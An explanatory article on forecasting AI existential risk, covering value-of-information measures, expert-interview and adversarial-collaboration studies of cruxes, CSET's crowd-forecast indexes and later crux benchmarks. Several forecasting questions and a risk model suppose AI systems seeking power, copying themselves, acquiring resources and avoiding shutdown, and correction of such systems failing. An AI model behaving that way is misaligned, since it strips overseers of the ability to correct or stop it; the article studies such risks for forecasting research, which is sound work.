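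McCaslin and colleagues could check how stable the scores were, because the same superforecasters had given one-minute answers to most of the questions two months earlier. The respondent with the 25% score had earlier given answers to the identically worded question that implied 1.8%. Across all the questions resolving by 2030, people's quick scores and their later ones were almost uncorrelated (0.03). Some of the change may reflect better thinking, since the later survey allowed about 20 minutes per question.

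The correlation was 0.99 for questions resolving between 2050 and 2070, but one respondent gave one of those questions an extreme score both times, and a single extreme pair can produce a high correlation almost by itself. For most of the other later questions, the correlation was between 0.1 and 0.4. Anyone who reports a score based on probabilities this small should also report how much the score changes when each input is doubled or halved.

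### Questions that would settle an argument

A question can teach two people a great deal and leave them as far apart as before. The value of discrimination (VOD) is the expected fall in their disagreement once they know the answer. If their probabilities for U are a and b, their disagreement is the KL divergence added up in both directions:

D(a, b) = KL(a, b) + KL(b, a)

VOD = D now − (P\*(C) × D after "yes" + (1 − P\*(C)) × D after "no")

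POM VOD = VOD / D now

P\*(C) is a compromise between the two forecasters' probabilities of a "yes". Its odds are the square root of the product of their odds. A positive VOD means the forecasters should expect to agree more once the question resolves, and a negative VOD means they should expect to agree less.

Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate this with Alice, who is 99% sure that AGI will arrive, and Bob, who gives it a 1% chance. Alice puts the probability of doom at 60% with or without AGI. Bob puts it at 60% if AGI arrives and 0.4% if it does not, which makes 1% overall. Their disagreement is 1.28, using base-10 logarithms. It would fall to zero if AGI arrived and rise to about 1.53 if it did not. Their odds of 99 to 1 and 1 to 99 combine to an even chance of AGI, so the expected fall in disagreement, or VOD, is about 0.52, which is 40% of the original disagreement.

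Neither Alice nor Bob believes the even chance assumed here, yet whether the question counts as bringing them together depends on it. With Bob's probability of 1%, the gap between them will almost certainly widen, and VOD is −0.23. With Alice's 99%, VOD is 1.27.

The panel question about M shows how much VOD can differ from VOI. Suppose two forecasters agree about everything except F, the chance that correction fails. One puts it at 10% and the other at 1%. The panel's verdict would remove 9% of the first forecaster's uncertainty and 6% of the second's, but POM VOD is about −1% because the verdict is not evidence about F. To narrow their disagreement, they would need a question about correction.

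### When the answer would change a decision

In decision analysis, "value of information" has an older and different meaning. Vose Software's *Value-of-information* page explains that extra information is worth having only if there is a fair chance that it would lead the decision-maker to choose a different option. Analysts express its value in money or some other measure of benefit, and the decision-maker has to weigh it against the cost of the information and sometimes the cost of waiting for it.

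Suppose a catastrophe would cost 100 units, and a government can buy a safeguard that is certain to prevent it. The government should buy the safeguard if the probability of catastrophe, as a percentage, is higher than the price in units. If the probability is 2.5% and the safeguard costs 3 units, it is not worth buying, and the expected loss is 2.5 units. If the government waits for the panel, it buys after a "yes", which raises the probability to 5.7%, but not after a "no", which lowers it to 0.77%. The chance of a "yes" is 35%, so the expected loss falls to 0.35 × 3 + 0.65 × 0.77 = 1.55 units. The panel's verdict is therefore worth 2.5 − 1.55 = 0.95 units.

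| Question | POM VOI | Decision value, safeguard costs 3 | Decision value, safeguard costs 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant question | 9.3% | 0.95 | 0 |
| One-in-a-thousand event | 1.0% | 0.047 | 0.04 |
| Clear but remote question | 0.25% | 0 | 0 |

When the safeguard costs 10 units, the order of the top two questions reverses. Neither verdict from the panel would lead the government to buy the safeguard, so the panel has no value to it, while the rare event would raise the probability to 50% and justify the purchase. The two measures diverge in this way whenever a question has a high POM VOI but none of its possible answers would move the probability across the threshold for action. They also diverge when the answer comes too late. A verdict in 2031 has no decision value for a government that must choose in 2029, but its POM VOI is unchanged.

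Even when the measures rank questions in the same order, they can give the same question different values. The software package *voi* calculates several standard decision-analytic measures, including the expected value of perfect information, which here is the value of knowing for certain whether catastrophe is coming. With the cheaper safeguard, that value is 2.43 units. The panel provides 39% of it, compared with 9.3% of the maximum on the other measure.

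Some people's threshold is so low that hardly any question about AI risk could change what they would do. One sceptic in Rosenberg and colleagues' project thought the policy response should be the same whether the chance of most of humanity dying was 1% or 25%. A question whose answer moved this person's estimate from one figure to the other would have a very high VOI but no decision value.

Neither measure shows what would happen if someone caused the event. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of AI regulation. New rules might reduce the risk, yet a forecaster could become more worried on hearing that the US had passed them, because only alarming developments would have persuaded Congress to act. The question would have a high VOI, and a reader who took the score as a measure of the rules' effect would wrongly conclude that they increase the risk.

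Decision value is the better guide for anyone with a particular choice to make, but it requires a list of options and a judgment of how bad a catastrophe would be, and people who share a risk model may disagree about both. POM VOI requires only probabilities, so it is more practical for choosing questions that many readers will use. Both measures take the forecaster's model as given. A graduate student in operations research, commenting on the LessWrong post *Value of Information*, observes that decision analysis tends to assume a complete and unbiased model. POM VOI makes the same assumption, so it gives a question no credit for the chance that its answer will reveal a route to catastrophe the forecaster had never thought of.

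## Do experts produce better questions, and do the questions explain their disagreements?

In 2024 the Forecasting Research Institute published two studies that used its measures of a question's value. One tested whether interviewing experts produces more informative questions about AI risk than those already on forecasting sites. For the other, the institute brought together people who disagreed about the risk and asked them to find questions that would change their minds. Both studies report scores as a percentage of maximum VOI. A question scoring 100% would remove all uncertainty about the ultimate question.

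### Turning interviews into questions

McCaslin and colleagues interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each for the conditional trees study, which ran from May 2022 to October 2023. They found the experts through their funder and their own networks. Thirteen of the 21 put the chance of AI-caused extinction by 2100 above 10%, and only one put it below 1%, so most of the ideas came from people who were already worried.

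Interviewees first estimated the chance of extinction. They then described events, usually at three successive dates, that would signal growing danger, and said how much each would change their estimate. Each event had to be at least 10% likely, either on its own or assuming an earlier event in the tree had happened. Anyone whose idea led to one of the project's most valuable questions would receive $1,000.

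The team drew 75 questions from these interviews. Rating a question properly takes about 20 minutes, so eight superforecasters first spent about a minute on each. To save the experts' time, five of the team's colleagues and collaborators, who knew the worried experts' views well, stood in for them at this stage. Thirteen questions went to the main survey, eleven from the interviews and two from Metaculus. The eight superforecasters rated all thirteen, while 11 experts each rated three or six chosen at random.

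This screening was unreliable. For questions resolving by 2030, the stand-ins tended to prefer those that the experts later scored lowest. As a check, the team had let through a question picked at random from the bottom half, about AI autonomously buying goods and services. The experts ranked it second among the 2030 questions. The screening had also removed a question about AI killing more than a million people, which got the superforecasters' highest score when the team brought it back in a later survey. Some of the best of the 75 questions may therefore never have been rated at length.

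### The comparison with popular questions

The later survey also covered eight more questions from forecasting sites, allowing a comparison of 13 interview questions with ten existing ones. The team had chosen the existing questions mainly for how many people were forecasting on them. The table gives the average scores for the five interview questions that superforecasters rated highest, the two that experts rated highest, and three from forecasting sites. Each superforecaster score is an average over seven or eight people, and each expert score over four to six.

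| Question | Source | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI unintentionally kills over a million people and the response is inadequate (2050) | Interviews | 6.34% | Not asked |
| AI shuts many people out of banking, voting or similar (2030) | Interviews | 3.55% | 1.26% |
| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years (2030) | Interviews | 1.68% | 0.64% |
| Developers shut down a power-seeking AI (2050) | Interviews | 1.59% | 3.00% |
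| Experts think extinction-level pathogens will be feasible and cheap (2030) | Interviews | 1.37% | 0.18% |
| AI spending is high, alignment looks very hard and politicians pay little attention (2070) | Interviews | 0.54% | 10.19% |
| No aligned AGI exists (2070) | Interviews | 0.37% | 14.71% |
| Success in aligning superintelligent AI (2030) | Forecasting sites | 0.28% | Not asked |
| An AI passes the Turing test in a well-known bet (2030) | Forecasting sites | 0.27% | 0.15% |
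| AI reaches parity with human intelligence (2040) | Forecasting sites | 0.14% | 4.19% |

Among questions resolving by 2030, superforecasters found the interview questions nine times as informative on average as the popular ones (p = .025). If the two kinds were equally informative, a difference this large would turn up about one time in 40. For questions resolving later, the ratio was eleven, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = .10).

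These averages depend heavily on a few answers. The published scores for the seven interview questions resolving by 2030 average 1.22%. Leaving out one superforecaster's score of 25% for the question about banking and voting lowers the average to 0.78%. Among the later interview questions, leaving out the one about a million deaths lowers the average from 1.56% to 0.60%. That question is close to the ultimate question, so its high score is less impressive than the same score would be for an early warning.

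The selection method also favoured the interview questions. Most of those in the comparison had done well in the one-minute round, where the raters included the same eight superforecasters. The questions from forecasting sites only had to be popular, and people often forecast on a question because the topic itself interests them. Two of the popular questions, about AI-made films and chess, scored 0.00%. The two interview questions that the team picked at random from the bottom half scored 0.02% and 0.26%, no better than the best popular question.

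The results therefore support interviews followed by screening over using popular questions. They don't show that interviews produce better questions than a skilled question-writer could by spending a few days trying to get high scores. The second comparison would matter more to anyone deciding whether to copy the method, because McCaslin and colleagues call the amount of labour it requires a primary limitation.

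The nine-fold advantage also applies only to the sceptical superforecasters, whose average estimate of AI-caused extinction by 2100 was 0.25%, against 16.8% for the experts. The experts rated only two of the popular questions, and they ranked one of these, on parity with human intelligence, third among their thirteen questions. The later interview questions averaged 5.9% with the experts, only 1.4 times the score of the parity question.

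The evidence that interviewing experts changes what the questions are about is more direct, because it doesn't depend on anyone's conditional probabilities. Questions about alignment, meaning whether AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, made up 20% of the topic labels in the interview set and 12% in a set of 265 questions from forecasting sites. Questions about harms caused by AI made up 20% and 7%. Questions about the speed of AI progress were less common in the interview set (36% against 48%). One team member checked 31 of the experts' ideas about alignment and judged that existing questions covered only two of them wholly or mostly. Interviews can therefore show forecasting sites which subjects they are missing, even if the scores are too noisy to rank individual questions.

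Experts and superforecasters often valued different questions. Experts gave their highest score to the question about whether an aligned AGI exists by 2070. The superforecasters gave it a low score, and on average a "no aligned AGI" answer would have made them slightly less worried. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that these superforecasters took the lack of an aligned AGI as a sign that there would be no AGI at all. The superforecasters also seemed to prefer questions about concrete harm, but with so few raters this could be chance.

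Seven of the superforecasters later estimated the chance of extinction under all 16 combinations of answers to four high-scoring questions. Their average estimate would rise to 10.7 times its starting value if all four dangers materialised and fall to 0.3 times if none did. That starting value had itself changed since July 2023. By early 2024, one superforecaster had gone from 0.1% to 0.4% and another from 1% to 4.2%, although none of the four questions had resolved. Both estimates had roughly quadrupled, whereas superforecasters expected a "yes" on the power-seeking question to multiply their estimates by 2.4 on average. McCaslin and colleagues attribute the two changes to events in the intervening months or to the exercise of thinking through the combinations, neither of which the tree included.

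### The search for cruxes

The study with opposing groups was an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out what evidence would bring their views closer. Rosenberg and colleagues recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had put the chance of AI-caused extinction by 2100 below 1% in the institute's 2022 tournament. The other 11 participants, labelled "concerned", were mostly AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject well. The ultimate question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe (human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years) by 2100.

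The project ran for eight weeks in April and May 2023. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group. They summarised each other's views and then tried to think of cruxes. Participants and staff came up with about 250 ideas. The staff turned 33 of them into questions on which everyone spent about ten minutes, and wrote four more detailed questions that took about an hour each. Participants estimated how likely each question was to resolve "yes" and how likely a catastrophe would be if it did.

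The table shows the median participant's probability of a "yes" and median score for some of these questions. They all resolve by 2030 except the one on economic growth, which resolves in 2070.

| Question | Concerned: chance of "yes" / score | Sceptics: chance of "yes" / score |
|---|---|---|
| Explosive economic growth, above 15% in a year | 43% / 8.93% | 2% / 0.02% |
| Respected alignment researchers change their minds about the risk | 20% / 2.43% | 3% / 0% |
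| Major powers go to war | 11.5% / 2.04% | 2% / 0% |
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 25% / 1.35% | 1% / 0.90% |
| Superforecasters change their minds about the risk | 30% / 0.43% | 5% / 1.15% |
| Technologies that could cause extinction are on the way | 40% / 0% | 20% / 0.45% |
| US growth averages above 4% a year | 25% / 0% | 10% / 0% |

The concerned group's best questions for 2030 were mostly about alignment and alignment research, and the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and demonstrations of harmful power-seeking. Six questions had no value to the median person in either group, including some often-discussed ones such as whether AI will speed up economic growth by 2030 and whether governments will require companies to test models before release.

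One of the best questions for both groups was whether people they trust would change their views on the risk. The median concerned participant's estimate would fall to 6% if respected alignment researchers became less worried, and the median sceptic's would rise to 1% if superforecasters became more worried. These questions show whom each group trusts, but a risk modeller can't learn much from them without knowing what would change those people's minds.

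Some participants changed their estimates during the project, and their reasons are a rough check on the scores. Six concerned participants lowered theirs, and three of them cited how governments and the public were responding to AI after the release of GPT-4. One went from 60% to 30%. Yet the concerned group's median scores for the questions about AI policy were all below 1%, and the score for required testing was zero. Three people is a small sample, but their reason was unexpected given the group's scores.

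Rosenberg and colleagues also looked at each participant's highest-scoring question. The median of these top scores was 5.3% in the concerned group and 9.5% among sceptics. Both medians are probably too high, because each top score is the largest of up to 37 rough estimates, and the largest tends to be an overestimate.

### Why the best crux closes so little of the gap

One of the questions expected to do most to narrow the disagreement between sceptics and concerned participants was whether METR (then called ARC Evals) or a similar group would find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. In an example from Rosenberg and colleagues, one sceptic and one concerned participant gave risk estimates 22.7 percentage points apart, and they expected the answer to reduce this gap to about 21.5 points, or by roughly 5%. Sceptics unpersuaded by theoretical arguments said that a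 real demonstration would move them, and their median estimate would rise from 0.1% to 1%. If years passed without such a finding, the concerned group would become a little less worried.

Even the best question can be expected to bring two forecasters closer only if they disagree about how likely a "yes" is. A consistent forecaster's current estimate is the average of the estimates they would hold after a "yes" and after a "no", weighted by the chance of each. If two forecasters agree on those chances, the average gap between them after the answer can't be smaller than the gap today.

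The three-step model shows the difference. Suppose companies have deployed the agents, and two forecasters agree that correction would fail 10% of the time if the agents sought power. One gives power-seeking (M) a probability of 25% and the other 2%, so their estimates of catastrophe are 2.5% and 0.2%, a gap of 2.3 percentage points. They are waiting for the expert panel, which says "yes" 80% of the time if M is true and 20% of the time if it is false. The first forecaster expects a "yes" with probability 35% and the second with 21%. A "yes" would widen the gap to 5.0 points and a "no" would narrow it to 0.7. With a compromise probability of 27.6% for a "yes", the expected gap is 1.89 points, about 18% smaller than the current one.

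The earlier pair who disagreed only about correction (10% against 1%) would get no such benefit. Both give "yes" a 35% probability. Their gap of 2.25 points would grow to 5.14 after a "yes" and shrink to 0.69 after a "no", so the expected gap would still be 2.25 points.

The question about evaluators worked comparatively well because the groups disagreed about how likely such a finding was (25% against 1%). But the sceptics' low starting point limits how far any question can be expected to move them. Someone who puts the risk at 0.12% can give at most a 0.6% chance to an answer that would raise their estimate to 20%, because 0.6% of 20% already accounts for the full 0.12%. The Forecasting Research Institute argues similarly in its summary of the project that if a single question could greatly reduce a large disagreement, the people involved would probably already disagree less.

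Several answers together might explain more of the disagreement, but the participants did not forecast combinations of cruxes. Adding up the separate effects would be wrong because the cruxes overlap. For example, if evaluators find that AI can copy itself, then AI can probably also write and deploy other AI systems. Unclear criteria may also have weakened some questions. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's post on the website LessWrong found several of them confusing and thought that one criterion was much harder to meet than the others listed with it.

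### Disagreements about the distant future

By the end of the project, the median estimate had moved from 25% to 20% in the concerned group and from 0.10% to 0.12% among the sceptics. The groups remained far apart even though the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, the median concerned participant spent 31, and each group could summarise most of the other's arguments in a final survey.

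A reader of the institute's post on another forum noticed that the sceptics' summary left out one argument. The concerned group had argued that humanity will survive only if many things go right, which is also the objection Soares and Lifland made to Carlsmith's chain of premises. The sceptics argued the opposite, that extinction requires many things to go wrong, though both groups were multiplying probabilities.

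Small changes of mind are not unusual in projects like this. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked scholars who had taken part in such collaborations whether anyone's beliefs had shifted. About 34% said yes, 24% said no and 41% said it was complicated. Some in the last group said their theory had become more precise, or that they now knew when each side's theory held.

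Rosenberg and colleagues found much more agreement when they asked about a longer period and a wider range of harms. Over the next thousand years, the median concerned participant gave a 40% chance to at least one of several very bad outcomes from AI, including extinction, the loss of half the population and a severe fall in well-being. The median sceptic gave 30%. The groups also agreed that AI would probably outperform people at more than 95% of economically important kinds of thinking by 2100 (88% and 90%). But they gave very different median dates for when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future (2045 for the concerned group and 2450 for the sceptics).

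Timing is therefore a large part of the disagreement, and a question that resolves in 2030 can't provide much evidence about what will happen between 2100 and 2450. The groups also disagreed about how often AI systems would develop dangerous goals, how well society would respond, and how hard it would be to kill every human. The difficulty of killing everyone doesn't explain much by itself, since the groups' medians were still 32% and 1% when the question was whether AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100.

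Rosenberg and colleagues trace some of these differences to broader worldviews. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group pointed to what humans did to other large mammals and argued that a more intelligent species often drives less intelligent ones to extinction. The concerned group was also more willing to rely on theoretical arguments with many steps.

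Two readers of the institute's summary questioned whether this last difference is really about worldviews. One said the concerned group might accept such arguments only about AI, which would be special pleading. The other replied that anyone who predicts a break with history has to explain why it will happen, and so needs a longer argument than someone who expects things to go on as before. Asking the same people about unrelated subjects could test the first suggestion. Rosenberg and colleagues say they would like to do this, and to see whether people who trust theoretical arguments forecast better or worse.

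Other parts of the debate may not be about predictions. *Why They Disagree*, a working paper about discussions of AI risk on the *Lex Fridman Podcast*, sorts the speakers' premises into definitional, factual, causal and moral ones. Forecasting questions are best suited to factual premises and can provide some evidence about causal ones. They can't settle what "catastrophe" should mean or how much risk is acceptable.

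### When people divide the world differently

Both studies compared people's answers to a shared list of questions. Molly Hickman, who worked on both, and Rajashree Agrawal criticise this approach in *The promise of conditional forecasting for parameterizing our models of the world*. They argue that people often disagree because they think with different "primitives", the basic concepts they use to understand a subject. A tree that suits one person's thinking may misdescribe another's.

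In one example, Arjun and Bernice consider two questions about how institutions would handle two different crises. Arjun thinks in terms of general institutional competence, so once he knows one answer, he learns little from the second. Bernice thinks a government may handle one kind of crisis well and another badly, so she needs both answers. If a survey scores each question separately, both questions may look equally useful to both people, although Arjun needs only one of them.

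The same thing can happen with the three-step model. Suppose a forecaster thinks that careless deployment, unprevented power-seeking and failed correction all depend on how competent AI companies are. The forecaster can still supply probabilities for A, M and F. But an incident that raised their probability for M would also raise their probability for F, because it would suggest that the companies are less competent than they seemed. A modeller who changed only M would underestimate how worried the forecaster had become.

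Hickman and Agrawal suggest that people build their own trees and then make forecasts on each other's. They could then see whether they disagree about a probability, about how much an answer matters, or about which questions belong together. This seems better for understanding a disagreement between two people, but it would become impractical for larger groups. If each of the 22 participants in the adversarial collaboration had built a tree, they would have needed 462 sets of forecasts to cover each other's trees. A shared tree takes much less work, and it produces scores that researchers can average. A compromise would be to use individual trees to choose the questions for a shared one.

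They also tested question-writing at a small tournament at Manifest 2023, a forecasting conference. Half the participants wrote cruxes for hard questions, such as what percentage of the world's married couples will be same-sex couples in 2050. The other half judged the cruxes by making forecasts, without knowing which came from people and which from a version of GPT-3.5 that Hickman and Agrawal had trained for the task. On average, the judges found the model's cruxes more informative than the human ones. Hickman and Agrawal stress how small the tournament was. Its writers also had far less time than the experts McCaslin and colleagues interviewed, so the result doesn't show that a model could have replaced those experts.

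### A crowd as arbiter

If two groups of experts disagree about a near-term forecast, they can get another opinion before the outcome is known. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) tested using a crowd for this purpose in *Wisdom of the Crowd as Arbiter of Expert Disagreement*. The paper is about the future relationship between the US Department of Defense and Silicon Valley, which is too broad a subject for a single forecasting question.

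CSET interviewed and surveyed 17 experts and policymakers and broke the subject into measurable parts. It then divided them into those who expected the relationship to improve over the next five years and those who expected it to stay the same or get worse. Both groups made forecasts on the parts, as did a crowd of nearly 400 people on CSET's forecasting site, who made more than 2,700 forecasts.

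The groups' forecasts differed significantly on three measures, and the crowd agreed with the pessimists on all three. Both expected more Americans to have low confidence in the military, lower revenue for big technology companies, and less valuable defence contracts for those companies. CSET treats the crowd as a reliable third party in such cases because earlier studies have found that crowds forecast well on clearly defined questions.

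Crowd forecasts can't settle every kind of disagreement. Nearly half of the optimists thought that a stronger US technology sector would improve the relationship, but none of the pessimists did. Forecasting the sector's strength wouldn't settle this, because the groups disagree about the effect of that strength. Some of the three significant differences may also be due to chance, since there were only 17 people and many possible measures.

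A crowd could settle less of the disagreement about AI risk. It could estimate the probability that evaluators will find that AI can copy itself and avoid shutdown, which the concerned group put at 25% and the sceptics at 1%. But in Rosenberg and colleagues' example, the actual answer was expected to close only about 5% of the gap between the pair, and a crowd's estimate would be weaker evidence than the answer.

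### Tests against real changes of belief

McCaslin and colleagues put their study's ultimate question and four of its most informative indicators on Metaculus in August 2024 so that a larger crowd could forecast them. The series also includes four pairs of conditional questions, in which forecasters estimate the chance of extinction if an indicator resolves "yes" and if it resolves "no". More forecasters would reduce the influence of any one extreme answer, but they too would only be predicting how they would change their minds.

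Two papers from 2026 test cruxes without relying on such predictions, although AI models write the questions in both. *CruxBench* (Dai, Piao and colleagues, 2026), a project that includes researchers from the Forecasting Research Institute, uses prices on the prediction market Polymarket. It takes 293 questions on which people had bet, such as whether the jewels stolen from the Louvre would be returned by the end of the year. For each question, a model read up to ten news articles and wrote one crux that should resolve within a given 30-day period. Another model worked out when and how the crux had resolved. The score is the KL divergence between the market's average price in the 24 hours before the crux resolved and its average in the 24 hours after.

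A single price change isn't enough to calculate a crux's value of information (VOI), because nobody can observe how the price would have moved after the other answer. But across many cruxes, likely answers occur more often than unlikely ones, so the average score estimates the average VOI of a model's questions.

The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.016 bits. Picking a moment at random would have scored 0.007 bits, because prices move anyway, and picking the best moment with hindsight would have scored 0.129 bits. Only three of the eight models did significantly better than random timing. More capable models tended to write better cruxes (correlation 0.90), so models released since then may well score higher.

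Wording made a large difference in the Louvre example. Claude's question was whether the police would identify or arrest a suspect, while another model, DeepSeek-V3.1, produced a question about whether they would arrest and charge one. The arrests moved the market by 0.135 bits. The charges came four days later, after traders had already adjusted their bets, and moved it by only 0.002 bits. A question about AI incidents that resolves only after an official finding could lose most of its value in the same way.

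Dai and colleagues acknowledge that other news may have caused some of the price changes. Their method also needs an active market on the ultimate question, and a trustworthy market on human extinction would be hard to run because nobody could collect on a "yes". The method can therefore show who is good at writing cruxes, but it can't directly score the cruxes in the institute's two studies.

Reber, Reber and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?*, tested whether AI models can predict what their forecasts will depend on. They had models forecast the same event many times and looked for factual questions on which the forecasts disagreed and whose answers could have changed the conclusion. They then compared these questions with the cruxes that a model named beforehand. The study covered 15 Metaculus questions and 59 college basketball games.

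The two lists overlapped less than if the researchers had shuffled the cruxes between them at random. For a question about whether Frontier Airlines would go bankrupt, a model named the company's cash reserves as a crux in advance. Cash reserves are not a crux if every forecast makes the same assumption about them, but the forecasts might differ on how much a rival airline's recent bankruptcy matters. For the basketball games, the model that named the cruxes had read all the reports the forecasts were based on, so missing information can't explain the mismatch there.

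Reber and colleagues did not test people, who may be better than these models at identifying their own reasons. But both of the institute's studies depend on people's ability to say in advance what would change their minds. Researchers could check this ability by recording forecasters' predicted updates, then asking for new estimates after the questions resolve. McCaslin and colleagues propose this check for when their first questions resolve in 2030, and suggest applying the method to subjects where the answers come sooner.

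## How can many small questions say something about one large variable?

The sceptics and worried researchers in the adversarial collaboration found no single question whose answer was likely to close much of the gap between them. An alternative is to ask many questions about the same variable, each providing a little evidence.

In a 2017 paper for IARPA, the research agency behind the US intelligence tournament, Tetlock proposed "clusters of short-term questions" that are each easy to resolve and that together could shift an important debate (quoted in Page, Aiken and Murdick, 2020, *Future Indices*). In his 2015 talk, he had given the example of a cluster on whether China is becoming more aggressive. Its questions might cover whether the Chinese navy will try to block US ships in part of the Western Pacific, whether Chinese and Japanese forces will clash over disputed islands, and how much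 China will spend on defence.

Margaret Levi doubted that small clashes would prove aggression. Tetlock told her that clusters cover "multiple, somewhat distinct things". The questions need to be distinct because ten questions about clashes in the same sea might provide little more information than one.

Tetlock wanted each side of a debate to write questions and to say in advance how much the answers would change their minds. In the most ambitious version, two camps of economists, Keynesians and supporters of austerity, would each write ten or twenty questions they expected to answer better than their opponents. A camp would win if it forecast more accurately on both its own questions and its opponents'. Tetlock doubted that famous pundits would agree to take part, since their fans already expect them to win.

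### Foretell's five steps

In 2020 CSET tried a simplified version of the idea on Foretell, its crowd forecasting site. Page and colleagues describe five steps:

1. Write a scenario set three to seven years ahead and break it down into predictors, the trends that would lead to it. One predictor was rising tension between the US and China.
2. Find metrics for each predictor, such as the value of US–China trade.
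3. Collect past values of each metric and ask the crowd to forecast future ones. Foretell had about 1,000 registered forecasters, mostly graduate students in relevant fields.
4. Project the past values forward with a standard statistical method and compare the result with the crowd's forecast. The difference is the trend departure.
5. Put the departures on a common scale and combine them.

CSET wrote three scenarios for 2025. In "Domestic & Securitized", tensions with China rise and the AI industry declines. In "Virtually Integrated", tensions ease and the industry booms. In "Tense Economic-Security Balance", tensions rise and the industry booms. CSET left out the fourth combination because the experts it consulted thought it unlikely.

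Trade shows how the scale works. US–China trade in 2019 was $560 billion, which was $109 billion below the projection. The projection's 95% confidence interval, the range that should contain the true value 95% of the time if the past pattern continues, was $71 billion. Dividing one by the other gives the standardised trend departure:

109 / 71 ≈ 1.5

Dividing by the interval lets us compare metrics that normally vary by different amounts. A $109 billion shortfall would be less surprising if trade often varied by that much. For 2021, the crowd forecast a larger shortfall of $142 billion, but the unusual 2019 figure had widened the interval to $156 billion, so the departure was only 0.9. Page and colleagues' measure tends to become less sensitive once a change is under way, which is a drawback for tracking a long decline in relations.

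Four metrics made up the tensions predictor. The table shows two ways to weight them. A positive departure means the crowd expected the metric to move towards greater tension.

| Metric | Trend departure | Equal weights | More weight on trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less US–China trade | 0.9 | 25% | 50% |
| Fewer O visas (for people with extraordinary ability) going to Chinese nationals | 1.1 | 25% | 20% |
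| More Americans with an unfavourable view of China | 0.5 | 25% | 20% |
| More Chinese incursions into Japanese airspace | 0 | 25% | 10% |
| **Weighted average** | | **0.6** | **0.8** |

Both averages suggest rising tension, but they measure how surprising the forecasts are, not how strongly they support the predictor. The Covid-19 pandemic could have reduced both trade and visas for Chinese nationals without any change in relations between the governments. A modeller would also need to know how likely each departure was with and without rising tensions, which Foretell did not ask.

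### Why there was no score for each scenario

Page and colleagues chose not to average the predictors in the same way to get a score for each scenario, because they had too few metrics and predictors, and a second round of averaging would magnify any errors in choosing and weighting them. Instead, they looked at which way each predictor pointed and concluded that the two scenarios with rising tensions were the most likely.

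A simple average of the published predictor scores could have gone badly wrong. The scores were 0.6 for rising tensions, 0.2 for rising defence spending on AI research, 0.2 for rising commercial investment in it, −0.3 for rising migration of skilled workers and 5.2 for growth in remote technology jobs. The last score came from a single metric, the share of job adverts for software engineers that allowed remote work. The table averages the scores of the predictors that apply to each scenario, reversing the sign where the scenario involves a fall (or, for remote jobs, no rise).

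| Scenario | Simple average | Average with each score capped at 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Virtually Integrated | 0.86 | 0.02 |
| Tense Economic-Security Balance | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Domestic & Securitized | −0.86 | −0.02 |

The simple average puts the Virtually Integrated scenario far ahead, although Page and colleagues had concluded that events were moving away from it. Capping the scores changes the ranking of the scenarios. Page and colleagues argue that technical choices should matter little because the aim is to detect only big changes. That may be true of individual metrics, but in a scenario score one very big change can outweigh all the others.

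Some predictors had no metrics. In *Three Possible 2025 Worlds that Should Inform Policy Today*, Aiken and Page (2020) list eight predictors for the scenario Tense Economic-Security Balance and ask readers to suggest metrics for three of them. Two of those three are about growing political conflict, one over open research and the other over skilled migration and supply chains, and such conflict is much of what distinguishes this scenario from the others. The three predictors that Foretell did measure for it all appear in one of the other scenarios too. A cluster of questions can therefore be biased towards whatever is easy to count, just as a single question can.

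### How accurate the crowd was

CSET later checked the crowd's forecasts for 16 metrics that had resolved. On the standardised scale, the crowd's average error was 0.34, compared with about 0.55 for the projections. The crowd was clearly closer on eight metrics, the projection was clearly closer on three, and the other five were ties. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because if the two methods were equally good, the crowd would still be closer on at least eight of the 11 untied metrics about one time in nine. CSET also warns that some questions stayed open during the period they covered, so forecasters may have seen some of the data, although this made no material difference in the cases CSET checked.

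Trade in 2020 was one of the metrics. The projection was $635 billion, the crowd's average forecast was $510 billion, and the actual figure was $560 billion. The crowd was closer than the projection, but repeating the 2019 figure, which was also about $560 billion, would have beaten both. Testing the crowd against several simple methods would better show how much it adds.

Four of the crowd's biggest errors came in two pairs. Forecasters expected the Defense Department's AI contracts and AI grants to be well above trend, but both were below it. They also expected funding for facial recognition companies and media controversy about the technology to stay on trend, but both fell sharply. The errors on defence spending are a particular problem because defence spending was one of the two predictors behind Page and colleagues' conclusion about the scenarios. The paired errors also show that 16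 metrics can provide fewer than 16 independent tests of a crowd.

None of this tests the link between the metrics and the scenarios. If CSET had chosen the wrong metrics, a crowd could forecast every one of them perfectly and still reveal little about the world of 2025.

CSET later used the crowd to judge between disagreeing experts. In January 2022, Foretell joined INFER, a forecasting programme at the University of Maryland (Russell, 2022, *Foretell Now Part of INFER Program Supporting U.S. Government Policymaking*). INFER later became the RAND Forecasting Initiative, which the research organisation RAND has since closed. The programme published 409 questions, and a public archive preserves the 298 that were scored.

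Agachi, Pasternak Jørgensen and Hickman describe a successor to this method in *Integrated Strategic Forecasting*. Their method also breaks scenarios into drivers and observable signals, but uses value of information to choose the questions. Analysts then feed the forecasts and the forecasters' reasons back into the scenarios, and reconsider the breakdown when a question resolves unexpectedly.

### Indexes of forecasts

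Metaculus now combines questions into indexes. An index is a weighted average of forecasts on a scale from −100 to 100 (Hickman 2025, *Announcing Indexes*). The person who creates an index chooses the questions, their weights and whether a "yes" to each one raises or lowers the index. By mid-2026 Metaculus had three indexes, on how widely society uses AI (21 questions), readiness for AGI in 2030 (8) and threats to US democracy (40).

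The readiness index came from a workshop. Participants imagined that AGI would arrive in 2030 and chose three questions to ask an oracle about the world just before then. They narrowed the list to eight questions, and each person divided ten points among those eight. Two questions tied for first. One was about laws that would require companies to follow their own safety policies, accept outside audits and be transparent. The other was about a public list of AI safety incidents.

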